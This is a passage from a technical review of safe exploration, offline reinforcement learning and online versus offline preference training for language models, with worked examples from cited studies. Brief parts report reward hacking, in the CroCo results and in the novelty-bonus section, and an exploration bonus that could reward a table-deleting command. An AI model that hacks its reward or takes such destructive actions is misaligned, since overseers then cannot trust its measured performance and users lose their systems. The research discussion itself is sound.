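One objection is that nobody needs an agent that does well in every computable environment, including absurd ones. An agent that weighs probabilities can decide that another trial isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0.5, while another action earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that this date will never come. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets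 nothing, any later trial has an expected value below 0.46, so it should stop for good, and it will never find out if the action starts earning 1 at step 200.

This objection limits what the theorem means in practice. So does the lack of a date for the disaster, since a product that runs for five years may be retired first. But the theorem does rule out any guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best behaviour, whatever environment it is in, without risking its own destruction. A learner that has to survive must either know something about the dangers or be allowed to leave some questions unanswered.

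### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A learner can also learn about dangers from someone else. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never chooses exploratory actions itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is likely to hand control to a mentor, who picks the actions while Mentee watches. The rest of the time, it does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

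Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and cells that dispense rewards. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in only about 7 percent of steps.

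However, Mentee is guaranteed to be as safe as its mentor only while exploring. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself at other times if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation are wrong. They describe an earlier algorithm by Kosoy that avoids this risk by taking an action in a given state only if the mentor has already taken it there. This algorithm can become better than the mentor at choosing among those actions, but it can't try new ones, such as a repair that no engineer has used.

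A less restrictive arrangement would let the assistant propose its own actions and have an engineer veto the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up, but they doubt that a mentor always can in complex environments. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may fail to see the danger when someone else proposes it. For example, an experienced engineer might never think of running a particular series of forty commands but still approve it after reading it.

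### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be too expensive or may not answer in time. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a learner that has no mentor. In each round it sees an input, such as a customer's request, and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

This problem is hopeless without further assumptions. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to unlimited reward and the other to unlimited loss. The learner can't tell beforehand which is which, so it can only guess. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that committing is worthwhile for the most familiar input, and that the reward for committing changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. Much like SafeOpt, their learner starts from a safe place and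 knows the maximum rate at which the reward can change.

One impossibility result is that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This can happen when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar input is infinite. Many standard bandit algorithms commit in the first round because they begin by trying each action once.

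The other result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one, and the maximum slope is 1. From what the learner knows, committing could earn 1 every round or lose 999 every round. A single trial would show which is true but could lose 999. If the learner always abstains, it avoids that loss but never finds out what committing would earn, and it could miss a total of 1,000. Either way, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

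Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the inputs into small groups and commits on each group until it has evidence that the group is harmful. SafeOpt, by contrast, requires evidence of safety before a trial. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can wait for evidence of harm because the maximum slope limits how bad any mistake inside the boundary can be. These mistakes are small enough for later rewards to make up for them.

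Liaw and Plaut proved that the average regret per round eventually approaches zero if the inputs always come from the same distribution, but this can take a very long time. With n numbers describing each input, the main part of their bound on total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2). Halving the corresponding average per round takes about 2 to the power n + 2 times as many rounds, which is 8 times as many if one number describes each input and 4,096 times as many if ten do. Text requests vary in far more than ten ways, and Liaw and Plaut describe the result as most meaningful in low dimensions.

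The boundary also expands slowly. In the main version of the algorithm, its radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, T, so going from a million rounds to a billion increases it by only half, from about 14 to about 21. If very unfamiliar requests are common, the learner keeps turning them away and its regret can stay close to linear, which Liaw and Plaut call the price of caution.

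Their model also needs an option that is always safe. An assistant that isn't sure how to speed up a slow but working checkout can leave it alone. But if the checkout is down, doing nothing loses sales every minute, and a driverless car can't safely abstain in the middle of a motorway.

### What simulated tests leave open

Cautious learners are still mostly tested in simulation, as they were in 2019, when OpenAI released Safety Gym, a well-known set of simulated robot tasks. Prajapat and colleagues tested their 2025 method, SageDynX, on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone that had to fly along a heart-shaped path in disturbed air. The learner didn't know exactly how the vehicle would respond to its controls, and nobody could reset it after a mistake.

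SageDynX keeps a set of models of the vehicle that fit the data so far. It carries out a plan only if, under every model in the set, the vehicle stays within its limits and can return to a region known to be safe. Among the plans that pass this test, it looks for ones that both provide new information and help with the task. Prajapat and colleagues compared it with a controller that learned nothing new and with a learner that explored first and turned to the task only after 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. They measured each one's regret, which is how far it strayed from the path of an ideal controller with a perfect model of the vehicle. Over 10 runs per task, SageDynX's total regret was about a tenth of that of the other two, and they report that it learned quickly without compromising safety.

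This is good evidence that a cautious learner does better if it explores only what its task requires. It does not show how much reward the learner loses because of the safety limits, since the main comparison did not include a learner without those limits.

Simulated tests also tend to satisfy the assumptions behind the algorithms. For example, SageDynX's guarantee requires a known bound on the random disturbances, and the people who build a simulator decide how large the disturbances are. In the grid world, Mentee wasn't given the locations of the traps, but its model of each cell included a trap among the four things the cell could contain. On a live system, a learner may face kinds of danger that its model leaves out.

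The number of runs is a separate problem. If a learner completes 10 independent runs without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as 26 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 20 clean runs it could be 14 percent, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1 percent. Doing many times that number of runs is practical in a simulator, but they measure the accident rate in the simulator. On a real machine or a live checkout, each of the 300 runs risks a real accident.

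## What can be learned from logged behaviour without new trials

A company that runs a coding assistant accumulates records of thousands of repairs, which it can study without exposing another customer to a trial. Researchers call training on such logged data alone offline reinforcement learning, and an organisation only has to record its normal operations to collect the data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, suggest this method for medicine, online education and recommendation systems, where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately.

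### Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Suppose the log covers n = 100,000 bugs. For bug i it contains the situation sᵢ, the action aᵢ, the reward rᵢ, and the probability π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ) with which the old policy π₀ took that action. The inverse-propensity estimate of a new policy's average reward is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ).

The weight wᵢ is large if the new policy π takes the recorded action much more often than the old one did.

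Suppose a log covers 100,000 bugs. The old policy picked a rare fix at random for 1 percent of them, and the new policy would always use it. About 1,000 records show the fix being used, and each gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The other 99,000 get a weight of zero. If the fix worked in 600 of the 1,000 cases, the new policy's estimated success rate is 600 × 100/100,000 = 0.6. If the old policy never used the fix, every record gets a weight of zero, and the estimate is zero however good the fix is.

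The formula is right on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes, but a single estimate can be far off. In the example, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 0.024. If the old policy had used the fix for only 0.01 percent of bugs, about ten records would each have a weight of 10,000. One more success among them would then raise the estimate by 0.1, and the standard error would be about 0.24.

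Clipping reduces this variance by capping the weights. A cap of 50 in the 1 percent example would halve the random error, but it would also halve the estimate, from 0.6 to 0.3. Clipping works better when only a few records have very large weights, because it then distorts only a small part of the total.

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model that predicts rewards and uses the log to correct its errors:

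V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q̂(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))].

Here q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward, and q̂(s, π) is the average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. If the model predicts 0.55 for the rare fix and the 1,000 records average 0.6, the correction adds 0.05. The large weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards, so the standard error falls from 0.024 to about 0.016. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. If an action never appears in the log, its estimate rests entirely on the model's prediction, because there are no records to correct it.

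Long tasks are much harder because the weight of a recorded run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task with one situation, where the old policy chooses between two actions at random. Over 20 steps, a new policy that always picks the same action would match only about one recorded run in a million. They call this problem the curse of horizon, and doubly robust estimation doesn't remove it.

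### Coverage, and how a policy can beat every recorded run

In that example, half of all recorded steps still show the result of the action the new policy prefers. A learner can use those steps if it estimates the value of each action in each situation instead of looking for whole runs that match the new policy.

What matters then is the log's coverage of situations and actions. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of steps in which policy π would be in situation s and take action a, and let d^D(s, a) be the share of such steps in the log. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

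C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

A small C(π) means the log contains many examples of everything the policy would do. In the two-action example, C(π) is 2 no matter how long the task is. It is 100 for a policy that always uses a fix that appears in the log 1 percent of the time, and infinite if the fix never appears.

The records can sometimes support a prediction even when the ratio is infinite. If rewards depend on a few known features in a simple way, the records only have to cover those features. For example, a log might contain repairs that clear a cache and repairs that restart a service, but none that do both. The records are enough to predict the result of doing both if the two effects add up, but the prediction may be wrong if they interact.

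A model that learns about steps separately can also do better than any run in its log, by combining parts of different runs. Suppose some engineers find a faulty component in 10 minutes but take 50 minutes to patch it, while others take 40 minutes to find it and 15 to patch it. Every recorded repair takes 55 or 60 minutes, but a policy that combines the quick diagnosis with the quick patch takes 25.

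The combination works only if the situation after diagnosis is the same in both groups. If the quick patch relied on a backup that the slower engineers had made while diagnosing, the stitched policy could fail, and nobody could foresee this from a log that omitted the backup. The log must also contain both halves, because stitching can't supply a patch that nobody has used.

### Pessimism about poorly recorded actions

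When an offline learner compares many actions, it tends to pick one whose few records happen to look good. Pessimism guards against this by judging each action by the low end of its plausible value. Suppose the log contains three fixes for the same bug, and the learner computes a 95 percent confidence interval for each:

| Fix | Records | Recorded success rate | Low end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
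| Usual fix | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Cache reset | 400 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Library upgrade | 4 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded success rate chooses the library upgrade, which worked all four times it was tried. But a fix that works only half the time has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding four times in a row. A pessimistic learner chooses the cache reset, because the confidence interval for its success rate has the highest lower bound. Conservative UCB proposes actions by the upper bound instead, because a trial would soon correct an overestimate. An offline learner can't run new trials, so using the lower bound is safer.

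If the intervals hold, the chosen fix's true success rate is at least the low end of its interval, which is at least as high as the low end for any other fix. The learner therefore loses, relative to any given fix, at most the gap between that fix's true success rate and its low end. This gap is about 0.01 for the usual fix. If the library upgrade works 90 percent of the time, its gap is 0.58, so the guarantee is nearly useless. If the cache reset's true rate is 0.78, the learner loses 0.12 repairs per bug and does not detect the loss.

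A similar result holds for tasks with many steps. With n records, a pessimistic learner's shortfall against any policy π′ is at most a multiple of √(C(π′)/n), where C(π′) is larger when the data cover π′ less well, provided its model of values is suitable. With enough records, the learner therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, including policies stitched together from parts of different records. Without pessimism, the bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the learner might choose.

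Some logs are better than this bound suggests. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies logs ranging from an expert's records to broad mixtures of good and bad actions. For one-step decisions that depend on the situation, ten times as many records reduce the error bound about tenfold if they come from a near-expert, but only about threefold if they are mixed. If there is only one situation and the old policy took the best action more than half the time, choosing the most common action in the log reduces error even faster as records are added.

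*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) made the bound more specific. Each combination of situation and action adds more to the bound if the best policy would need it often, the log rarely contains it, or its results are unpredictable. Gaps in the log therefore matter little where the best policy never goes. For an action with no records, Yin and Wang's algorithm subtracts a penalty on the scale of the largest possible total reward.

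### Conservative Q-learning and improvement over a baseline

Counting records doesn't work when almost every situation is new, such as when a neural network processes bug reports. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't require counts. It trains a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward for taking an action in a situation.

Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action using the reward that followed and the highest predicted value of any action in the next situation. Suppose the log contains a repair worth 0.7, but the network wrongly predicts 0.95 for a command that nobody has run. The update uses 0.95 as if it were achievable, which raises the value of earlier actions that lead to that situation. In online learning, the agent would soon run the command and discover the error.

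Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training objective, which in its common form is

λ × average over logged situations of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged)].

The actions with the highest predicted values dominate the first term in the brackets, so training pushes those values down. The second term pushes up the value of the recorded action. With a large enough λ, the unrecorded command falls below 0.7. A very large λ makes the learner imitate the log, and a very small one leaves the error in place. The shop would normally choose λ by trying the resulting policies, but offline learning rules out such trials.

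Safe policy improvement compares the new policy directly with a trusted baseline. The learner keeps every model of the environment that fits the log and chooses the policy with the best worst-case improvement:

maximise over π the minimum over models M of [J_M(π) − J_M(π₀)],

where J_M(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn if model M were true.

Suppose two models of the environment fit the log. In one, the default policy earns 0.9 and the new policy 0.6. In the other, they earn 0.4 and 0.5. A learner that maximises worst-case reward chooses the new policy, whose worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.4. A learner that maximises worst-case improvement over the default keeps the default, because switching could lose 0.3. Keeping the default always gives an improvement of zero, so, as Jiang and Xie explain, the chosen policy is never worse than the default if the true environment is among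 the models considered. If the default policy produced the log, the log also automatically covers that policy.

### When good coverage is still not enough

A log that covers everything might seem to solve the problem. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it may not, which confirmed a conjecture from 2019. They considered two common assumptions:

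- Realisability means that the learner's set of candidate Q-functions includes the correct one for the best policy.
- Concentrability means that C(π) stays below a fixed number for every policy, so the log covers everything that any policy could reach.

Their theorem describes a family of tasks with up to S situations, two actions and only two candidate Q-functions. The coverage coefficient is at most 16, and the candidates include the correct Q-function for every policy, which is more than realisability requires. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than c × S^(1/3) records must, on some task in the family, fall short of the best policy by

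J(π\*) − E[J(π̂)] ≥ c′/(1 − γ).

Here π\* is the best policy, π̂ is the learned one, c and c′ are constants, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step it is delayed. The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), so the learner loses a fixed fraction of that maximum. A hundred yes-or-no features can describe about 10³⁰ situations, and the cube root of that number is about ten billion.

The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The log includes situations that no policy can reach, and patterns in them mislead the learner about the reachable ones. A log produced by real policies can't contain unreachable situations, but a second theorem shows that a weaker form of the problem remains. The number of records needed then grows with a power of S, or exponentially with either the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

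Realisability and concentrability together are therefore not sufficient for efficient learning. It becomes possible if a third condition, completeness, also holds. Completeness requires that working back one step from any candidate Q-function gives a function that is also a candidate. Adding a single candidate to the set can violate this condition.

Live trials can also make up for what the log lacks. If a learner can start new trials from the situations in the log, good coverage and correct candidates for every policy are enough. But a live shop can't be reset to those situations.

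### Adding a little randomness to the log

A company can improve its future logs by occasionally taking actions that its policy would rarely choose. If the assistant used a new fix on a randomly chosen 1 percent of bugs, 100,000 bugs would yield the 1,000 records in the first example. This would lower the average reward by at most 1 percent, provided no reward is negative.

Zhu and Kveton (2021) write in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that companies commonly leave most traffic, say 95 percent, on the existing policy and spread the rest evenly over all actions. They proved that spreading it evenly is often wasteful. Suppose the existing policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the company must keep at least 80 percent of its expected reward, whatever reward each action yields. Any one action might be the only one that yields a reward,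 so each must keep at least 80 percent of its old probability.

The best even mixture that meets this condition has probabilities of 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton instead reduce every probability to 80 percent of its original value, which gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. They then use the remaining 0.2 to raise the lowest probabilities until they are equal, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. Over 100,000 cases, the rarest action gets about 26,000 records instead of 20,500, with the same guarantee.

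Like the guarantees for conservative bandits, this one covers only average reward and assumes that no action has a negative reward. The method gives traffic to every action on the list, so someone must remove the dangerous ones first.

### Moving from the log to live learning

How optimistic a live policy should be about uncertain actions depends on how long the company will use it. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, compared a pessimistic learner, an optimistic one and a combination called OTO, all of which start with a log and then act. In their pessimistic method, the low end of each action's estimated value range can never fall, so an action it doesn't pick in the first round can never overtake the one it does.

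OTO takes the optimistic action while it has exploration budget left and the pessimistic action otherwise. Conservative UCB has to build up its budget before it can explore. OTO instead counts in advance the budget it would gain by taking the pessimistic action in every remaining round, so it can explore at the start, when it has the most time to use what it learns.

One simulation had 20 actions and 2,000 past records, all from ten actions that earned 0.5 on average. In one version, the unrecorded actions all earned 0.25, and the pessimistic learner did better than the optimistic one. In the other version, one unrecorded action earned 0.75. The pessimistic learner still did better over 200 rounds, because the optimistic learner had no time to benefit from exploring. Over 2,000 rounds the optimistic learner did much better, since a learner that stays with the recorded actions loses 0.25 per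 round, or 500 in total. OTO's results were generally between those of the other two, and when it was given the number of rounds, it followed the optimistic learner throughout the 2,000-round run.

The theory behind OTO limits how much less it can earn than the old policy. In the 2,000-round simulation, this limit is about 0.51 per round, which is more than the old policy earned, so the good results there are empirical and not guaranteed by the theory.

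In a second experiment, Sentenac and colleagues used recorded clicks on mobile advertisements to simulate a company replacing its prediction model. They trained a model on a random sample, used it to choose 30,000 advertisements, and trained six new models on the resulting log. All six predicted clicks better than the old model on held-out records from that log, but worse on a random sample of advertisements. The log contained only advertisements that the old model had chosen, so it was a poor test of how the new models would choose among all advertisements.

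The learners then chose between models using simulated traffic. When one of the new models was better than the old one, the pessimistic learner got more clicks over 3,000 rounds and the optimistic learner got more over 300,000. With moderate settings, OTO came close to the better of the two at both lengths. The model that looked best on the log did worse than all three learners in every scenario.

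### How far the theorems apply to large neural networks

The guarantees for pessimism require calculations that are practical for simple models but not for large networks. One method must find the worst Q-function that still fits the data, and another needs a reliable interval for every prediction. Jiang and Xie explain that practical versions replace these steps with approximations that invalidate the proofs. Using a larger network doesn't always help, because adding candidate functions can violate completeness.

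Many practical systems just penalise a new policy for moving away from the old one, often using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to an action. This penalty is weak because a ratio of a million adds only about 14 to it. Jiang and Xie cite work on language models in which such penalties alone failed to keep the new policy within the range of its data.

The lower bounds prove that no algorithm, including a network, can succeed on every task that meets certain assumptions. A network could still succeed at software repair, which may have regularities that the hardest tasks lack. Yin and Wang note that offline learning often works far better in practice than worst-case bounds suggest.

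Coverage is hard even to measure for a language model, because the model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. If a new model is only 5 percent more likely than the old one to produce each word fragment in an answer of 1,000 fragments, the inverse-propensity weight for the whole answer is more than 10²¹. That makes the formula useless for judging whole answers, but the records may still be useful in other ways. Researchers have therefore run experiments that train language models on fixed and on fresh feedback.

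## Experiments comparing fixed and fresh feedback for language models

Most of these experiments concern preference training, which developers use to make a chatbot's answers more helpful. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers can train a reward model, which gives each response a score. If response y scores r(y) and response y′ scores r(y′), the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers y is

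exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

A response that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, making the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

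Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the model keeps writing new responses as it changes, and either people or a reward model judge them. People give new feedback, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons adds no new human opinion. Researchers call both arrangements online, although only the one with human judges would involve trials on people.

### A tenfold saving in feedback

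At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much feedback a model saves if it learns online and chooses what to ask. They trained a version of Google's Gemma language model with about 9 billion weights. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and the model received one choice between two responses for each prompt it used. They compared four methods:

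| Method | Which version writes the responses | When the model learns | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original | After all the choices are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The latest retrained version | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online | The current version | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current version | After every 64 choices | The most uncertain pair out of 16 responses |

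The fourth method finds the most uncertain pair by adding 100 sets of small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5 percent. Each set separately estimates the probability that a rater will prefer one response to another. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, the algorithm selects the pair for which the 100 estimates vary most and has a rater compare the two responses. A rater's choice would add little information if all the estimates were 50 percent, because they would already agree that either response is equally likely to be preferred. But if half the estimates are 10 percent and the other half are 90 percent, the choice is good evidence against one half.

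One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair of responses was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse, so the researchers also had to prevent this collapse. Their training signal for a response was its predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair, minus one half. The algorithm processes each pair in both orders, so the two signals sum to zero. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal.

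The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training, which relied on fixed data, achieved with 200,000. The measure was how often the trained model's response beat the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. Exploration doesn't account for the whole difference, because the offline method also lacked the nudge and the frequent updates. The plain online method had both, and it did much better than offline training but not as well as the information-directed method.

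Asghari and colleagues also give a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they predict that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion offline. That takes the first curve five times beyond the 200,000 available prompts and the second 5,000 times beyond them. For the prediction to hold, every tenfold increase in online choices must go on being worth roughly a hundredfold increase in offline ones.

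All of these choices were made by a simulated rater instead of people. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had learned from real human feedback. The researchers chose a large model so that its preferences would be complex enough for the results to carry over to people. But the same rater also judged the final models. If it scored long answers too highly, for example, a model that learned to write long answers would have done well.

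The experiment also didn't penalize poor responses shown to the rater during training, because the win rate measures only how good the model is afterward. This method would show each real customer the most uncertain pair of answers, even if both might be bad. Meeting the minimum-performance guarantees that Deb and colleagues studied for this kind of feedback would sometimes rule that out, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the tenfold saving would then remain.

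### The dispute over why online training does better

Researchers had been trying for several years to explain why online training had an advantage. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) attributed the weaker results of offline training to a lack of exploration. The offline methods of the time could reliably find the best policy only if the comparisons covered all possible prompts and responses evenly, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. They proposed repeating DPO in rounds and collecting judgements on new responses each time.

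*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the coverage explanation. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy might give, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies that stay fairly close to the original model.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with A, B or C, and at first it writes A and B equally often and never C. The data compares only A with B, and raters prefer A 75 percent of the time. With its strength setting at 1, DPO trains the model to make A three times as likely as B. Probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent for A, B and C meet this goal, but so do 7.5, 2.5 and 90 percent, because the training objective depends only on A and B. In online training, a model that had drifted to the second solution would write C nine times out of ten, and the penalty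 for moving away from the original model would then push it back.

Nobody needs to judge C to compute the penalty. Song and colleagues used this in a hybrid method that learns preferences from the fixed comparisons and uses fresh, unjudged responses only to compute the penalty. The method did better than DPO at summarising text and on general chat benchmarks, so part of the benefit of online training requires only computing time and no trials on users.

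Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether coverage was the whole explanation. If it were, a model trained offline on everything an online model had written should do about as well as the online model. They used four public datasets and trained language models with 770 million weights. A model with 11 billion weights stood in for human raters. Both methods started from the same comparisons, which the online method used to train a smaller preference model to judge the fresh responses. At the same distance from the original model, the online models were generally better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

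The researchers then saved all the responses and judgements from the online run, in order. Training on this record in its original order reproduces the online run exactly. A model trained offline on the same record in shuffled order did little better than one trained on the original comparisons, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it came close to the online result. The researchers also tried better data, but a model trained offline on responses from the finished online models improved only slightly on its starting point.

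A plausible reason is that online training corrects mistakes while the model is making them. If the model starts adding a useless apology to every answer, the next batch contains apologies and the judge can give them low scores. With a shuffled record, the offline model may receive that correction before it has developed the habit, or long after. This explanation fits the finding that a small amount of shuffling did no harm, since the responses then still came from a model much like the current one.

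I don't think this result refutes the theorem. Even a complete record of an online run contains only a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so it doesn't meet the condition for DPO either. But the result shows that a company can't expect to close the gap just by adding an online model's output to its log. Tang and colleagues note that they didn't test state-of-the-art models, and the models they used were small even for 2024.

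Both explanations from 2024 have since had to make room for a third possibility, that coverage changes during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed DPO in rounds, with each round's responses coming from the latest model. A large enough first batch moves the model closer to its target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. Let C measure how poorly the original model covers the target, R how far away the target can be, and ε the remaining error in the learned weights. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is

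- offline, in the worst case: at least C/ε²
- in rounds: the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε).

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, that comes to 100 million comparisons offline and 250,000 in rounds. The proof concerns a simplified model in which preferences depend on a fixed list of features, so these numbers can't be used to predict how many comparisons a chatbot would need.

The difference was smaller in an experiment on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. Kim and colleagues measured the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. It was 32.0 percent before training, 41.3 percent after three passes of offline DPO and 45.4 percent after three rounds of the on-policy version. Offline DPO did slightly better on a few other benchmarks, including one for truthfulness. The on-policy model also received new judgements in every round, while the offline model reused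 its first set, so some of the on-policy model's advantage may come from having more feedback.

In the latest work, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) questions whether fresh responses are the main cause. In Zhang's controlled experiments, a key factor was the separate preference model that methods working in rounds use and DPO lacks. An offline method can use one too, and Zhang proposes training such a model first and then transferring what it has learned to the language model. The Gemma experiment partly supports Zhang's explanation. When Asghari and colleagues trained online without a reward model, the result was better than offline training but well short of their full online method. But their offline method also had a reward model and still needed far more data, so a reward model can't be the whole explanation.

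Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, compared online and offline DPO using the same outside reward model. Offline training raised the score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept it there, while online training never moved it more than 0.2 from the starting point. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. On this account, the usefulness of fresh responses depends on how reliable the reward model is, because an online model keeps adapting to the reward model's biases while an offline model learns from only a fixed set of its judgements.

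### Responses that a model almost never writes

Sampling from the current model is a limited form of exploration. Language models normally pick each word fragment partly at random, so they sometimes write a response that isn't the most likely one, and training can reinforce it if it turns out well. But very unlikely responses are rarely sampled, so training rarely has a chance to reinforce them. If the correct fix for a bug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, it will appear in about one of every 625 batches of 16 attempts. It takes about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

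The information-directed method has the same limitation, because it chooses among 16 responses written by the current model. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the first batch must be large enough to cover the target, and in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the target's distance from the original model. Working in rounds removes much of the need for data after the first batch, but does not reduce the size of the first batch.

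Fixed data has an advantage here because it can come from outside the model. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that outside examples can show a model behaviour it would not yet reliably produce itself. An engineer's log may contain a repair that the assistant would need thousands of attempts to find. They add that offline preference training usually only adjusts the balance among responses the model can already reach.

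Without such examples, developers can reward the model for unusual answers. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus of this kind on problems whose answers a program can check. They compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the better ones, so it has nothing to reinforce when every answer in the group is wrong.

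The bonus uses the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Averaging them over an answer gives a vector h. The novelty of an answer, compared with earlier answers h₁, h₂ and so on, is

hᵀ(λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹h,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. To see what this does, take λ = 1 and vectors of length 1. If nine earlier answers all have the same vector, a tenth copy has a novelty of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, while an answer whose vector is at right angles to theirs has a novelty of 1. During training, the algorithm compares the answers within each group and adds a multiple of a similar score to the reward for being correct.

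Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's answers was right. The model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 answers as the GRPO model did with 256, which is 3.2 times fewer answers. The reduction was larger on two easier sets of mathematics problems, up to 13.4-fold. Ordinary GRPO helped when the model had only a few attempts, but with many attempts the GRPO model solved fewer problems than the untrained model because its answers had become too similar, a loss that the bonus prevented.

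In a separate test without further training, the researchers used a novelty measure based on a model's hidden states to pick varied answers from a large pool. Stronger models almost always found a correct answer sooner this way than with random picks, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse. Such a measure is useful only if the hidden states capture differences that matter.

Wrong answers to these problems also did no harm. The bonus goes to unusual answers whether or not they are correct, so on a live database it could reward an unfamiliar command that deletes a table just as it rewards an unfamiliar repair. Tuyls and colleagues do not settle how to encourage exploration where no program can check the answer, since a model may then find new ways to hack the reward.

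The same measure may be more useful for choosing which trials to run. In a preliminary test, Tuyls and colleagues had a model generate 2,048 candidate protein sequences at each of many lengths, then searched for plausible ones. Finding one took an average of 240.3 checks when they picked sequences at random and 6.7 when they picked for variety. They checked the sequences with software that predicts a protein's structure, whereas a real search would require much slower laboratory work.

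## What a trial costs on robots and in laboratories

A physical trial takes machine time and operator time, wears down equipment, uses materials, and can require repairs. Someone also has to set everything up again afterward, for example by picking up a cube that the robot knocked off a table.

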